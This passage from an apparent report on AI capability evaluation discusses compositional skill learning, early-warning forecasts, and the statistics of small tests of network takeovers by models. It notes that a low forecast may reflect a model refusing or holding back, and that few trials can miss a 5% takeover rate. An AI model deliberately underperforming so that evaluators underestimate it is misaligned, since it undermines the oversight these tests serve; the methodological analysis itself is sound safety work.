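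Models can also learn to combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues first taught a language model individual functions for changing strings of text, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two. The model could then handle longer combinations that it hadn't practised. Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't produce this ability. If dangerous skills behave similarly, a new training method could make a model much better at a whole task while its scores on the components stay the same.

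### Early warning and proof of safety

These forecasts are most useful for deciding what to test next. In the cyber results, the average number of steps completed was rising, which justified expensive tests of complete attacks before any model had succeeded at one. A false alarm only wastes some of the evaluators' time, so even a rough relationship, such as the one between general capability and hazardous knowledge, is useful here.

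Using a low forecast to justify releasing a model requires much stronger evidence. The forecast could be low because the model refused, held back or had too small a token budget. The untested step could also be easier than the analyst assumed.

Small direct tests have a related problem. Anterola and colleagues propose applying extra safeguards once a model's rate of complete takeovers is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of an exact confidence interval is above zero. This requires at least one takeover, and one is always enough. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of completing no takeovers in ten trials, in which case the extra safeguards would not apply.

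An evaluator would need 299 runs with no successes to show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 1%. Even then, the result would hold only for that network, token budget and version of the model and its tools.
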